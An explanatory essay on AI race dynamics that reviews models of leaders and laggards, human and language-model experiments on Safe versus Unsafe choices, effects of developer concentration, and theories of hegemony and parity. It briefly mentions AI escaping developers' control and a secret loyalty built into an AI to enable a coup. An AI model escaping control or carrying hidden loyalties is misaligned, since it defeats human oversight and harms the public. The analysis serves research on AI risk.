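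Making the technology safer doesn't always reduce the overall danger. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard can refrain from deploying its most powerful version if deploying it carries a disaster risk above about 17 per cent. Below that, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can. Safety research that lowered the risk from 18 to 16 per cent would therefore tempt the laggard to deploy that version, and the overall danger would rise. A large enough safety improvement would still reduce the danger. This complicates proposals for a leader to share its safety methods with rivals, since a small improvement might encourage a rival that was holding back to deploy.

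Stafford and colleagues mention that other countries could make a race safer by helping a reckless laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against taking this as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never lowers the minimum risk of disaster, but a larger gap between leader and laggard can raise or lower it.

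The model leaves out much of what patent economists mean by discouragement. Its research costs nothing and advances at a fixed average rate, so the laggard saves no money by quitting and cannot speed up by spending more. Stafford and colleagues have not modelled a race in which one side can give up, but they expect that effort and corner-cutting would peak around the point where such a race stops being competitive. If so, a leader trying to pull away might go through its most dangerous period just before its rival gives up.

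### Whether the laggard knows how far behind it is

A laggard can only be discouraged by a gap it knows about. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, compares races in which each state sees the other's capability with races in which each sees only its own. As in the race that Armstrong and colleagues described, safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The better performer doesn't always win, however. The chance that the first state wins is

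e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two performances, e is the mathematical constant and m is decisiveness. With a performance gap of 0.2, the better performer wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5, and 88 per cent if m is 10.

When decisiveness is low, a laggard has little reason to cut safety because doing so barely improves its chances. When decisiveness is high and the two states are close, a small cut can turn likely defeat into likely victory. A state therefore takes fewer risks when it learns that a rival is far ahead or behind, and more when it learns that the rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the reduction in risk-taking is larger in less decisive races. In an example with enmity at 0.9, openness makes the race safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

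In this model, even a laggard that is nearly certain to lose takes fewer precautions than the leader. In the most decisive races, the laggard's safety level is the leader's multiplied by one minus the enmity. If enmity is 0.9 and the leader is 0.45 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard only 0.05. The laggard's lack of caution does no harm in the basic version, because only the winner can use its technology. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's tests to cause a disaster too. This raises the danger, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. AI seems closer to the extended version, since a laggard can release a dangerous model whether or not it finishes first.

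Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping the United States would give up, and in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Instead, the United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000.

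They explain this by saying that the Soviet Union made claims it did not back up, and that states are often willing to hold back when they know they are far behind. They cite countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which are technically able to build nuclear weapons but do not race to do so, and treat North Korea as an exception because of its high enmity. These cases fit the model, but they also fit the contest between Alder and Birch. The United States was rich enough to catch up and had a great deal to lose, while Argentina and Brazil were not competing with a superpower for survival. We can't tell from these examples whether knowledge of the gap or the size of the stakes made the difference.

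### An experiment with 338 people

Researchers have run many experiments on how people take risks in contests, but few in which a risky choice both speeds up a technological race and adds to the danger over several rounds. Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) was an early laboratory study of a repeated patent race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added safety as a factor in the race.

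Online participants played in pairs, each as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more each round, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

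At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Each group had a maximum chance of a setback, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, which was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk throughout.

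Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their main regressions cover 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. Overall, these players chose Unsafe about 58 per cent of the time.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting data so that they could not fit them to the results. The data did not support the hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether their maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. A player's taste for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles before the race, did not predict Unsafe choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe more often, about 64 per cent of the time.

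Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypotheses and then explored the data for other patterns. The clearest was imitation. In their full specifications, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is much weaker. The table gives the estimated effect of being one step further ahead on the log-odds of choosing Unsafe, so a negative number means that players who are further behind choose Unsafe more often.

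| Regression | Without the player's first choice | With the player's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| One effect of position for all situations | +0.106 (p < 0.1) | +0.065 (not significant) |
| Full specification, after both players chose Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |

Only one of the four estimates supports the paper's title at the 5 per cent significance level, and only barely. That estimate applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Being one step further behind would then raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients in the same regression add up to a small effect in the opposite direction, with players who are further ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often.

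Part of the difficulty is that Unsafe choices put players ahead, so habitually reckless players will often be in the lead. This makes leaders look reckless even if leading doesn't change how anyone plays. When Fernández Domingos and Han add each player's first choice to the regression to allow for such habits, the estimate for falling behind becomes somewhat stronger. But one first-round choice is a crude measure of habit, and they caution against reading their results as cause and effect.

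The rules of the game make the result even harder to interpret. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and earns 1.4 units more per round than by choosing Safe, whatever the opponent does. Players who have given up on the prize and players desperate to catch up would both choose Unsafe, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Players also couldn't drop out or save money by investing less, so the experiment doesn't test the discouragement effect that economists found in models of patent races.

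The stakes in the game also differ from those in a race between states. The loser missed a £2 prize but kept the earnings from each round, and no one had to fear what the winner would do afterwards. If fear of domination drives laggards to gamble, the game would tend to understate how much they do so. But a real laggard could suffer from a disaster caused by its own AI even if it lost the race, which might make it more careful than these players.

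### The same game with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up co-authored by Fernández Domingos and Han. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three Google Gemini models.

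Being behind affected some models more than others. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). They suspect this happened because Unsafe choices put a player in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

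The prompt's description of the executive affected the models' choices more than the state of the race did. Across the seven models tested this way, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because a sentence in the prompt can change a model's behaviour this much, its behaviour as a laggard is poor evidence of what a company or a government would do.

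Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model can follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but identified how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A player that makes such mistakes may be unable to tell whether it is ahead or behind. The researchers ran the full set of questions only on Qwen, so the GPT, Claude and Gemini models may have tracked their positions much better or made similar mistakes.

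## Would fewer developers race less?

Most models of leaders and laggards have two competitors, but several companies build the most capable AI, and more could join them. If every competitor adds pressure to hurry, merging developers or keeping new ones out might slow the race. Such changes affect concentration (how many developers compete) but can also affect asymmetry (how unequal the developers are).

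Suppose Alder is ten months ahead of Birch, and Birch is two months ahead of a third developer, Cedar. If Cedar goes bankrupt, two developers remain and Alder's lead stays the same. If Alder buys Birch instead, two developers also remain, but Alder is now twelve months ahead of its closest rival. If Birch and Cedar merge and pool their chips, Alder's lead will probably shrink.

The usual measure of concentration doesn't show this difference. Competition authorities add up the squares of all the firms' market shares. A close contest between two firms with half the market each scores 0.50, while a market with a dominant firm at 70 per cent and ten rivals at 3 per cent each scores 0.499. A finding about "concentrated" markets may therefore not apply to both.

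### Why a monopolist might innovate

Long before AI, economists debated the related question of whether a monopolist has more or less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that it has less. Suppose Alder is the only company selling AI and earns 100 a year. A better model would raise its profit to 130, so the new model is worth 30 a year to Alder. If Birch, which sells nothing yet, built the same model and took all of Alder's customers, it would gain the full 130. Alder gains less because the new model mostly replaces profits it already has.

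Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) by considering what the monopolist loses if the newcomer innovates first. If Birch got the new model first and Alder's old one stayed on the market, the two companies would undercut each other's prices, leaving Birch with 60 a year and Alder with 40. Getting the new model first is worth 60 to Birch but 90 to Alder, which would earn 130 as a monopolist and 40 as a competitor. Alder would therefore pay more than Birch to get it first.

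Arrow's monopolist is under little pressure to innovate because it keeps its market either way, while Gilbert and Newbery's must innovate or share its market with a newcomer. A dominant AI developer would be in the same position as Arrow's monopolist only if nobody else could build the next model, so buying today's competitors would not be enough if investors could fund new ones next year. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, a patent keeps the newcomer out, whereas an AI developer may have to keep improving its models to do so.

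### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Neither argument includes the possibility that an innovation harms everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

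Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed and fewer into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *The Suicide Region* (2025) uses another model of racing to AGI to calculate how much of the loss from ruin a firm would have to bear before waiting became worthwhile again.

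In the paper's model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of doom only below the critical number of firms and raises it above that number. A much simpler example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the risk of disaster when a firm finishes first equals the share of its resources that it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to everyone else, and a disaster costs every firm 1. A firm's chance of finishing at any moment is proportional to its spending on speed. Firms discount the future at the rate at which one unit of spending on speed would produce AGI. The equilibrium risk is then:

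| Number of firms | Expected value of AGI to each firm | Risk with 1 unit of resources each | Risk with 4 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Positive | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| 3 | Zero | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | Negative | 27.4% | 28.7% |

When there are two firms, both expect to gain from AGI and want it soon. Extra resources mean it will arrive soon anyway, so each firm has less reason to hurry and can spend a larger share on safety. When there are six firms, each expects to lose from AGI and benefits from moving slowly because that delays a possible disaster. Extra resources shorten the delay because the other five firms will also finish sooner, so each firm tries harder to win.

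A government that restricts chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only a few firms are racing, although the restrictions would still delay AGI. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. But adding a competitor can also help, depending partly on its goals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve matters, and UChicago Harris explains that a government project that put safety first could encourage private firms to be more careful.

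### Three equal labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three equal companies. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for research that makes its AI more capable, and always uses 5 per cent for safety. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three stand to gain.

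A month of delay gives safety research more time, which usually reduces the danger in this model. Gan calculates a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month. For N equal labs, it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The hurdle rises with N partly because a lab that slows down alone removes only one Nth of the danger that all the labs would remove by slowing together. The second term comes from the chance of taking the prize from N − 1 rivals.

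In Gan's main example, the hurdle for three labs is 8.3 per cent a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains a head start and the industry takes all the danger into account, so the hurdle falls to 0.25 per cent. The formula gives the same figure for a single lab.

| Arrangement | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
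|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Merging three labs into two would therefore achieve only part of what a common rule would. Gan also holds each lab's computing power constant as the number of labs changes, so the table leaves out the extra speed a merged lab could get by pooling chips.

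Restraint by one lab alone achieves even less. If one of the three adopts the common rule's 0.06 per cent, the other two reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the improvement from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that rivals will respond to a credible commitment by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and if the prize is small enough, they speed up when one lab slows down slightly. The White House Accord of September 2026, which asks AI companies for safety controls and audits, would not slow this race because it doesn't limit anyone's speed.

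The 18 months is an input to the model, not a prediction. Gan takes it and the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to the value that makes them choose that share. Only the 69 months under a common rule is a result of the model, and it depends on further assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

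If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ can explain why labs would spend half their computing power on the race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Because the labs in his model are identical and cannot change course when a rival pulls ahead, his results concern the number of competitors, not the size of a lead.

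### Sharing every discovery

Another way to slow the race in Gan's model, without reducing the number of labs, is for every lab to immediately publish each discovery about making AI more capable. Alder can then no longer get ahead of Birch, because Birch can use whatever Alder finds. Since research can't improve any lab's odds of winning the prize, the contest disappears.

Sharing also changes how much of the danger each lab takes into account. When labs work separately, extra research at Alder brings forward its own arrival but adds only a third of the danger that the same increase at all three labs would add. When they share everything, Alder's research moves all three labs forward together, so it adds a third of both the speed and the danger that the same increase at all three would add. Alder then faces the same trade-off as the industry, and the labs slow to the pace they would follow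 under a common rule.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, while additional teams can increase the danger. The two results are compatible because a lab may stop racing either when its rival can't catch up or when nobody can get ahead. Between these extremes, moving faster can still change who wins.

Real publication would fall well short of Gan's ideal. If Alder published its discoveries three months late, it would have a three-month head start and some reason to race for it. It could also keep its best research private. Gan notes that foreign rivals would read the published findings too, but his model leaves this out. It also omits the harm that criminals or hostile governments might do with published methods, because the only danger it includes is AI escaping its developers' control.

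### Why two competitors might be the worst number

In an earlier paper, Polborn found that adding competitors beyond two makes a race safer. In his model, a player that loosens the restrictions on its technology is more likely to win but may push everyone past the unknown threshold for catastrophe. With more players, a small loosening is less likely to beat all the others, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for the player that causes it.

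In one of Polborn's examples, the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and even a small advantage greatly raises a player's chance of winning. His formula gives a 42 per cent risk of catastrophe with two players, 39 per cent with three and 21 per cent with ten. A single player poses no risk in this example because it wins without loosening any safeguards. Polborn's result requires that no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe.

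Gan and Polborn disagree largely because they assume different things about how much danger another developer adds. In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the most reckless developer, so adding one who is no more reckless doesn't increase it. In Gan's main version, each lab causes a smaller share of the total danger as others join, so it has less reason to worry about its own contribution. He also tries a version in which every new lab brings its own danger, and there the hurdle is 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. Each lab can become slightly more careful when a fourth joins, but the total danger still rises in his examples because there are more labs where something can go wrong.

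Choosing between these assumptions is hard without knowing what would cause the catastrophe. If the danger comes from one flawed method that every lab uses, another lab may add little risk, as in Polborn's model. If each lab's systems can escape control in different ways, every extra lab adds a chance of failure. In both models, though, risk is lowest when there is only one lab.

### A single Western project

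Some proposals would combine all Western AGI development into one project, though China would still have its own. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, sets out arguments on both sides. They call the answer very unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good.

The main argument for merging Western AI projects is that the merged project would have no Western rivals to race against. It could also pool its members' chips and pull further ahead of China, which would give it more time to pause when its AI became dangerous. It would have fewer separate systems to secure, and closer ties to the US government could help it defend against theft.

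Forethought expects domestic racing to fall by less than it might seem. Teams within the project could still compete with each other, and governments could regulate separate companies without merging them. Rival companies also sometimes compete on safety by looking for flaws in each other's models and publishing safety research to appear more responsible, and they may sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merger would remove some of these benefits along with the pressure to cut corners.

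The effect on China is harder to predict. The Chinese government would see a merger of Western projects as a sign that the United States considered AGI important enough to reorganise an industry around it. China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps faster than the West could, and try harder to steal the Western models. Forethought also mentions that China might blockade Taiwan to slow American development. The merged Western project might lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. Even if it gained a larger lead, politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to support a pause.

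Forethought is unsure how these effects on the race with China would balance out, but its best guess is that the race would probably intensify. It doesn't measure how much China would speed up, so this part of the case rests on judgement. If, for example, the merger added six months to the American lead and China's response took away eight, the West would have fewer competing developers but a smaller lead.

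Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its most advanced AI to the public, and few outside experts could expose misconduct. The project's managers and the US government would become less independent of each other. Forethought warns that this would make a coup easier, partly because someone could secretly build loyalty to a small group into the only advanced AI in the West. *The Manhattan Trap* also lists damage to liberal democracy among the dangers of an American race to superintelligence.

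The project could be designed to reduce the concentration of power, for example by training the main model and letting many companies adapt it and compete for customers. But it would open its models to them only as long as its rules required it to, whereas separate companies have to sell good products to survive. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project had become very powerful.

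An international project might avoid provoking a rival if that rival joined it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* discusses the pros and cons and includes a draft treaty. But if China did not join, it could see the project as much like a Western one.

### Protection for incumbents

Some critics object that slowing AI development would protect the companies that already lead it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Karpf has similar doubts about letting Amodei set the pace, because he thinks Amodei's company is winning.

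A rule can protect leaders even if nobody intends it to. If every developer slows down equally, the companies stay in the same order and the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken. Expensive mandatory safety tests cost each company about the same amount, which a large company can afford more easily than a new one. Companies that help write the rules may also prefer tests they already pass.

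Bueno de Mesquita suggests a less cynical reason for companies to ask for regulation. A company that would like to spend more on safety but fears falling behind can benefit from a rule that binds its rivals too. Support for regulation therefore isn't proof of self-interest, but the critics could still be right, because the same rule could make AI safer and keep new companies out.

How a rule is written can reduce the conflict. Gan distinguishes safety standards and limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, which would let companies profit at their customers' expense. He adds that his model does not prove that exempting developers from competition law would be harmless. Smaller developers could also face lighter requirements until their models became dangerous, although that would give them a chance to catch up, which would make the leader less willing to slow down.

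## What do theories of hegemony and the balance of power predict?

Nobody can regulate the contest between the United States and China the way a government can regulate its own AI companies. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether contests between states are safer when one side is far stronger or when the sides are evenly matched. They were thinking of armies, industry and trade, and most wanted to explain war. Only some also considered whether weaker states would build up their strength to catch up, which is closer to racing in AI.

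### Three theories of unequal power

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Great Depression was so severe partly because no country was stabilising the world economy. Britain had once done so by keeping its market open and lending in crises, but could no longer afford it. The United States could have taken over but was unwilling. Political scientists developed this argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that one dominant power, or hegemon, keeps order and discourages challengers. A hegemon may gain so much from order that it maintains it even if other countries contribute nothing.

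In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin added an account of how such orders end. The winner of a major war sets up an order that suits it. Other states later grow faster and become stronger, but the order still gives them the same benefits as when they were weaker. As Powell (1996) explains in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Gilpin traced the next great war to this disparity between power and benefits.

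Balance-of-power theorists expect states to build up or ally against whoever threatens to dominate, because nobody can force even a friendly strong state to stay friendly. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known of these theorists, wrote that "in international politics, success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*). Waltz predicted opposition to a dominant state but did not claim that an even balance would be peaceful. In 1964 he included peace in his definition of a stable system, but he later called this a mistake and used "stable" to mean only that the system lasts. Others in this school do expect a balance to keep the peace, because it restrains everyone's demands.

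In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued that the most dangerous moment comes when a challenger draws level with the dominant state. Countries industrialise at different times, so a latecomer can catch up through its own growth, without conquest. If it is dissatisfied with the existing order, it then has both a motive for war and a chance of winning. Before that point, Organski thought, the weaker side would be "plainly foolish" to fight, and the stronger side could get what it wanted without fighting. He and Jacek Kugler developed this theory of power transition in *The War Ledger* (1980).

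| Theory | Large, stable lead | Closing gap | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability | The leader keeps order and few states challenge it | Order weakens, and the risk of a major war grows | Nobody is strong enough to keep order |
| Balance of power | Others build up or ally against the leader | The expected result of their efforts | States restrain one another |
| Power transition | Peace, because the laggard would lose | Danger grows if the challenger is dissatisfied | War is likeliest if the challenger is dissatisfied |

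These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because Waltz and Organski were mainly predicting different things. A laggard facing a dominant rival might spend heavily to catch up, as Waltz would expect, and avoid war until it had done so, as Organski would expect. Dominance would then increase racing as measured by spending but reduce it as measured by the use of force, at least while the gap lasted. The theories do conflict over what happens once the laggard catches up, since many balance-of-power theorists would expect the contest to become safer and Organski would expect it to become more dangerous.

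### Has American dominance been peaceful?

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only great power, which scholars call unipolarity. Waltz expected other great powers to emerge soon and restore a balance. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that American dominance would be lasting and peaceful. A state slightly weaker than its rival can hope to win a war or a long arms race, but no state in 1999 could hope to beat the United States. A challenger would have suffered heavy losses and made a powerful enemy without gaining anything.

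Weaker states would therefore do better to bandwagon, or side with the stronger power. Wohlforth also expected the United States to prevent wars between other countries, since whichever side it supported would almost certainly win. He saw American withdrawal from world affairs as the main danger. The power transition school was just as confident. According to its publisher, *Parity and War*, a collection edited by Kugler and Douglas Lemke, shows that effective American leadership can secure peace for the next century.

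Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one. But he points out that the United States can still fight weaker states. He divides these into major powers, which can deter an American attack, and minor powers, which cannot. Every other country with nuclear weapons, from China to North Korea, counts as a major power.

During the Cold War, a minor power threatened by one superpower could often turn to the other. Under unipolarity it has no such protector. Even if the United States wants only to preserve the status quo, a minor power that doubts this may build up its own forces. Or it may try a small change, such as moving a border, because it doesn't know how much the United States will tolerate. Monteiro thinks American opposition to either step is likely to lead to war. If the United States withdrew instead, the major powers would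 be freer to fight each other.

He supports his case with a count of wars between states since 1816. His unit is one great power for one year, so a year with six great powers counts as six. The last row of the table instead gives his number of wars divided by the length of each period.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
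| Great-power years spent at war | 143 of 791 (18%) | 14 of 88 (16%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| New wars per decade | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The result depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Before 1946 there were about six great powers in a typical year, and a war involving one of them usually left several others at peace, which lowers the first percentage. Per decade, fewer wars involving a great power began under unipolarity than when there were several great powers, but more began than during the Cold War.

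The 59 per cent figure also covers only one country over a short period. Eleven of the 13 years come from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so the figure depends heavily on what American governments decided after the attacks of September 2001. Monteiro considers the period too short to test his theory. He uses the count to show that there is no evidence of a unipolar peace, and doesn't claim it proves that unipolarity is the most warlike arrangement. He also acknowledges research suggesting that recent wars have killed fewer people, but says it is hard to tell whether unipolarity contributed.

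Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, objects that Monteiro wrongly assumes states still form hostile blocs, and considers unipolarity more peaceful than theorists predict. In a later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro accepts that American dominance could last in a world with nuclear weapons, although he still expects frequent conflict. Neither he nor Wohlforth thinks a weaker state is likely to start a war with the dominant power to replace it.

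### Power and benefits

In Powell's model, safety depends on whether each state's share of the benefits matches its power, so neither parity nor dominance is safe in itself. The benefits could be territory or anything else that an international order divides between states.

Suppose Alder and Birch are now states, and Alder has 30 per cent of the benefits. Alder would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and Alder's losses from fighting would equal 10 per cent of the total. War is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 per cent to Alder, which is more than it has, so it has reason to demand a larger share. If Alder already had 55 per cent, war would still be worth 50, and Alder would be worse off if it started one. Alder is equally strong in both cases, but it can credibly threaten to fight only in the first.

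If Birch knows all these numbers, there is no war even in the first case. Birch offers Alder 50 per cent, which is just enough that Alder gains nothing by fighting, and keeps more than it could expect from a war. War becomes possible when Birch doesn't know how much fighting would hurt Alder. A larger offer makes an attack less likely, but leaves Birch with less if Alder would have accepted a smaller one.

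In Powell's worked case, each state knows only that the other's cost of fighting lies somewhere between nothing and 100 per cent of the total, with every value equally likely. If war would cost Birch 80 per cent, its best offer is 50 per cent, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that Alder attacks. If war would cost Birch only 20 per cent, it does better to concede nothing and accept a 30 per cent chance of attack. Averaged over all of Birch's possible costs, the probability of war is

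d − d²

where d is the difference between Alder's chance of winning and its share of the benefits. Once d passes one half, the probability stays at 25 per cent. For a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning and 30 per cent of the benefits, the formula gives 21 per cent. With 55 per cent of the benefits it gives just under 5 per cent. That is not zero because Alder's cost might now be anything, including almost nothing.

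The formula gives very different answers about dominance depending on who already has what:

| Alder's chance of winning a war | Probability of war if Alder has 50% of the benefits | Probability of war if Alder has 80% of the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 21% |
| 65% | 13% | 13% |
| 80% | 21% | 0% |
| 95% | 25% | 13% |

When the states share the benefits equally, parity is safest and dominance is dangerous, as many balance-of-power theorists believe. But when Alder has 80 per cent of the benefits, parity is the most dangerous case in the table, because Birch is strong enough to demand much more than it has.

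Each school had noticed part of this. Organski argued that as Birch grows weaker, it will accept worse terms rather than fight. Balance-of-power theorists worry that Alder will also demand more. The exact percentages depend on Powell's assumptions about costs. But as long as neither state enjoys risk for its own sake, war is least likely when each state's share of the benefits matches its share of power.

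Powell's result depends on how states bargain. He contrasts it with an earlier model by James Fearon, in which one state imposes a new arrangement and the other must accept it or fight. In that model, the probability of war doesn't depend on the balance of power.

### What two centuries of wars can show

Political scientists have also looked for an answer in the historical record, usually by comparing many pairs of states. Powell reviewed this work in 1996 and found that the results contradicted each other. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss, who studied conflicts from 1815 to 1965, found parity more peaceful. William Moul found preponderance more peaceful among the European great powers between 1815 and 1939. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found parity safer in the nineteenth century and preponderance safer in the twentieth. Zeev Maoz found no significant relationship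 between 1815 and 1976.

Powell suspected that these studies disagreed partly because they did not account for how states divided the benefits. In the table, moving from parity to an 80 per cent chance of winning makes war less likely for pairs like those in the last column but more likely for pairs like those in the middle column, so researchers who looked at only one kind of pair could reach opposite conclusions. But Powell had no good way to measure how satisfied a state was with its share, so his explanation is hard to test.

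Some later work favours power transition theory. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, treat parity as the opportunity for war and dissatisfaction as the willingness to fight one. They report strong support for this combination among major powers and some minor ones. Lemke (2002) extended the work to Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, and found that parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war there too, although how much they raised the risk varied by region.

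*Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) gives another reason why parity might be dangerous. States know least about what the other side would accept when they are near parity, so they are more likely to misjudge an offer. Powell's formula leaves out this effect because it assumes the same uncertainty at every balance of power. If Reed is right, a mismatch between power and benefits would be more dangerous near parity than the formula suggests.

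Parity and conflict may be associated because both result from how and where states formed. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, observes that states tend to form in regional clusters. Neighbours that became independent under similar conditions tend to be similarly strong, and their relative strength changes little afterwards. How and where they formed may also bring them into conflict.

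Gibler tried several measures of the conditions under which states formed. Each measure alone removed the statistical relationship between parity and the outbreak of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no relationship between parity and war in the same period.

If relative strength rarely changes, these studies mostly compare different pairs of states, such as two equal neighbours with two unequal ones, and have few chances to observe the same pair before and after a large shift in power. Even a reliable finding that equal pairs fight more often would not show whether a leader in AI could make war less likely by widening its lead. The studies also count disputes and wars, so they can't show whether a weaker state stopped competing or only avoided fighting.

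### From armies to AI

Segal describes the AI world as bipolar, meaning two powers dominate it. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three. The arguments about unipolarity therefore concern what might happen if the American lead grew much larger.

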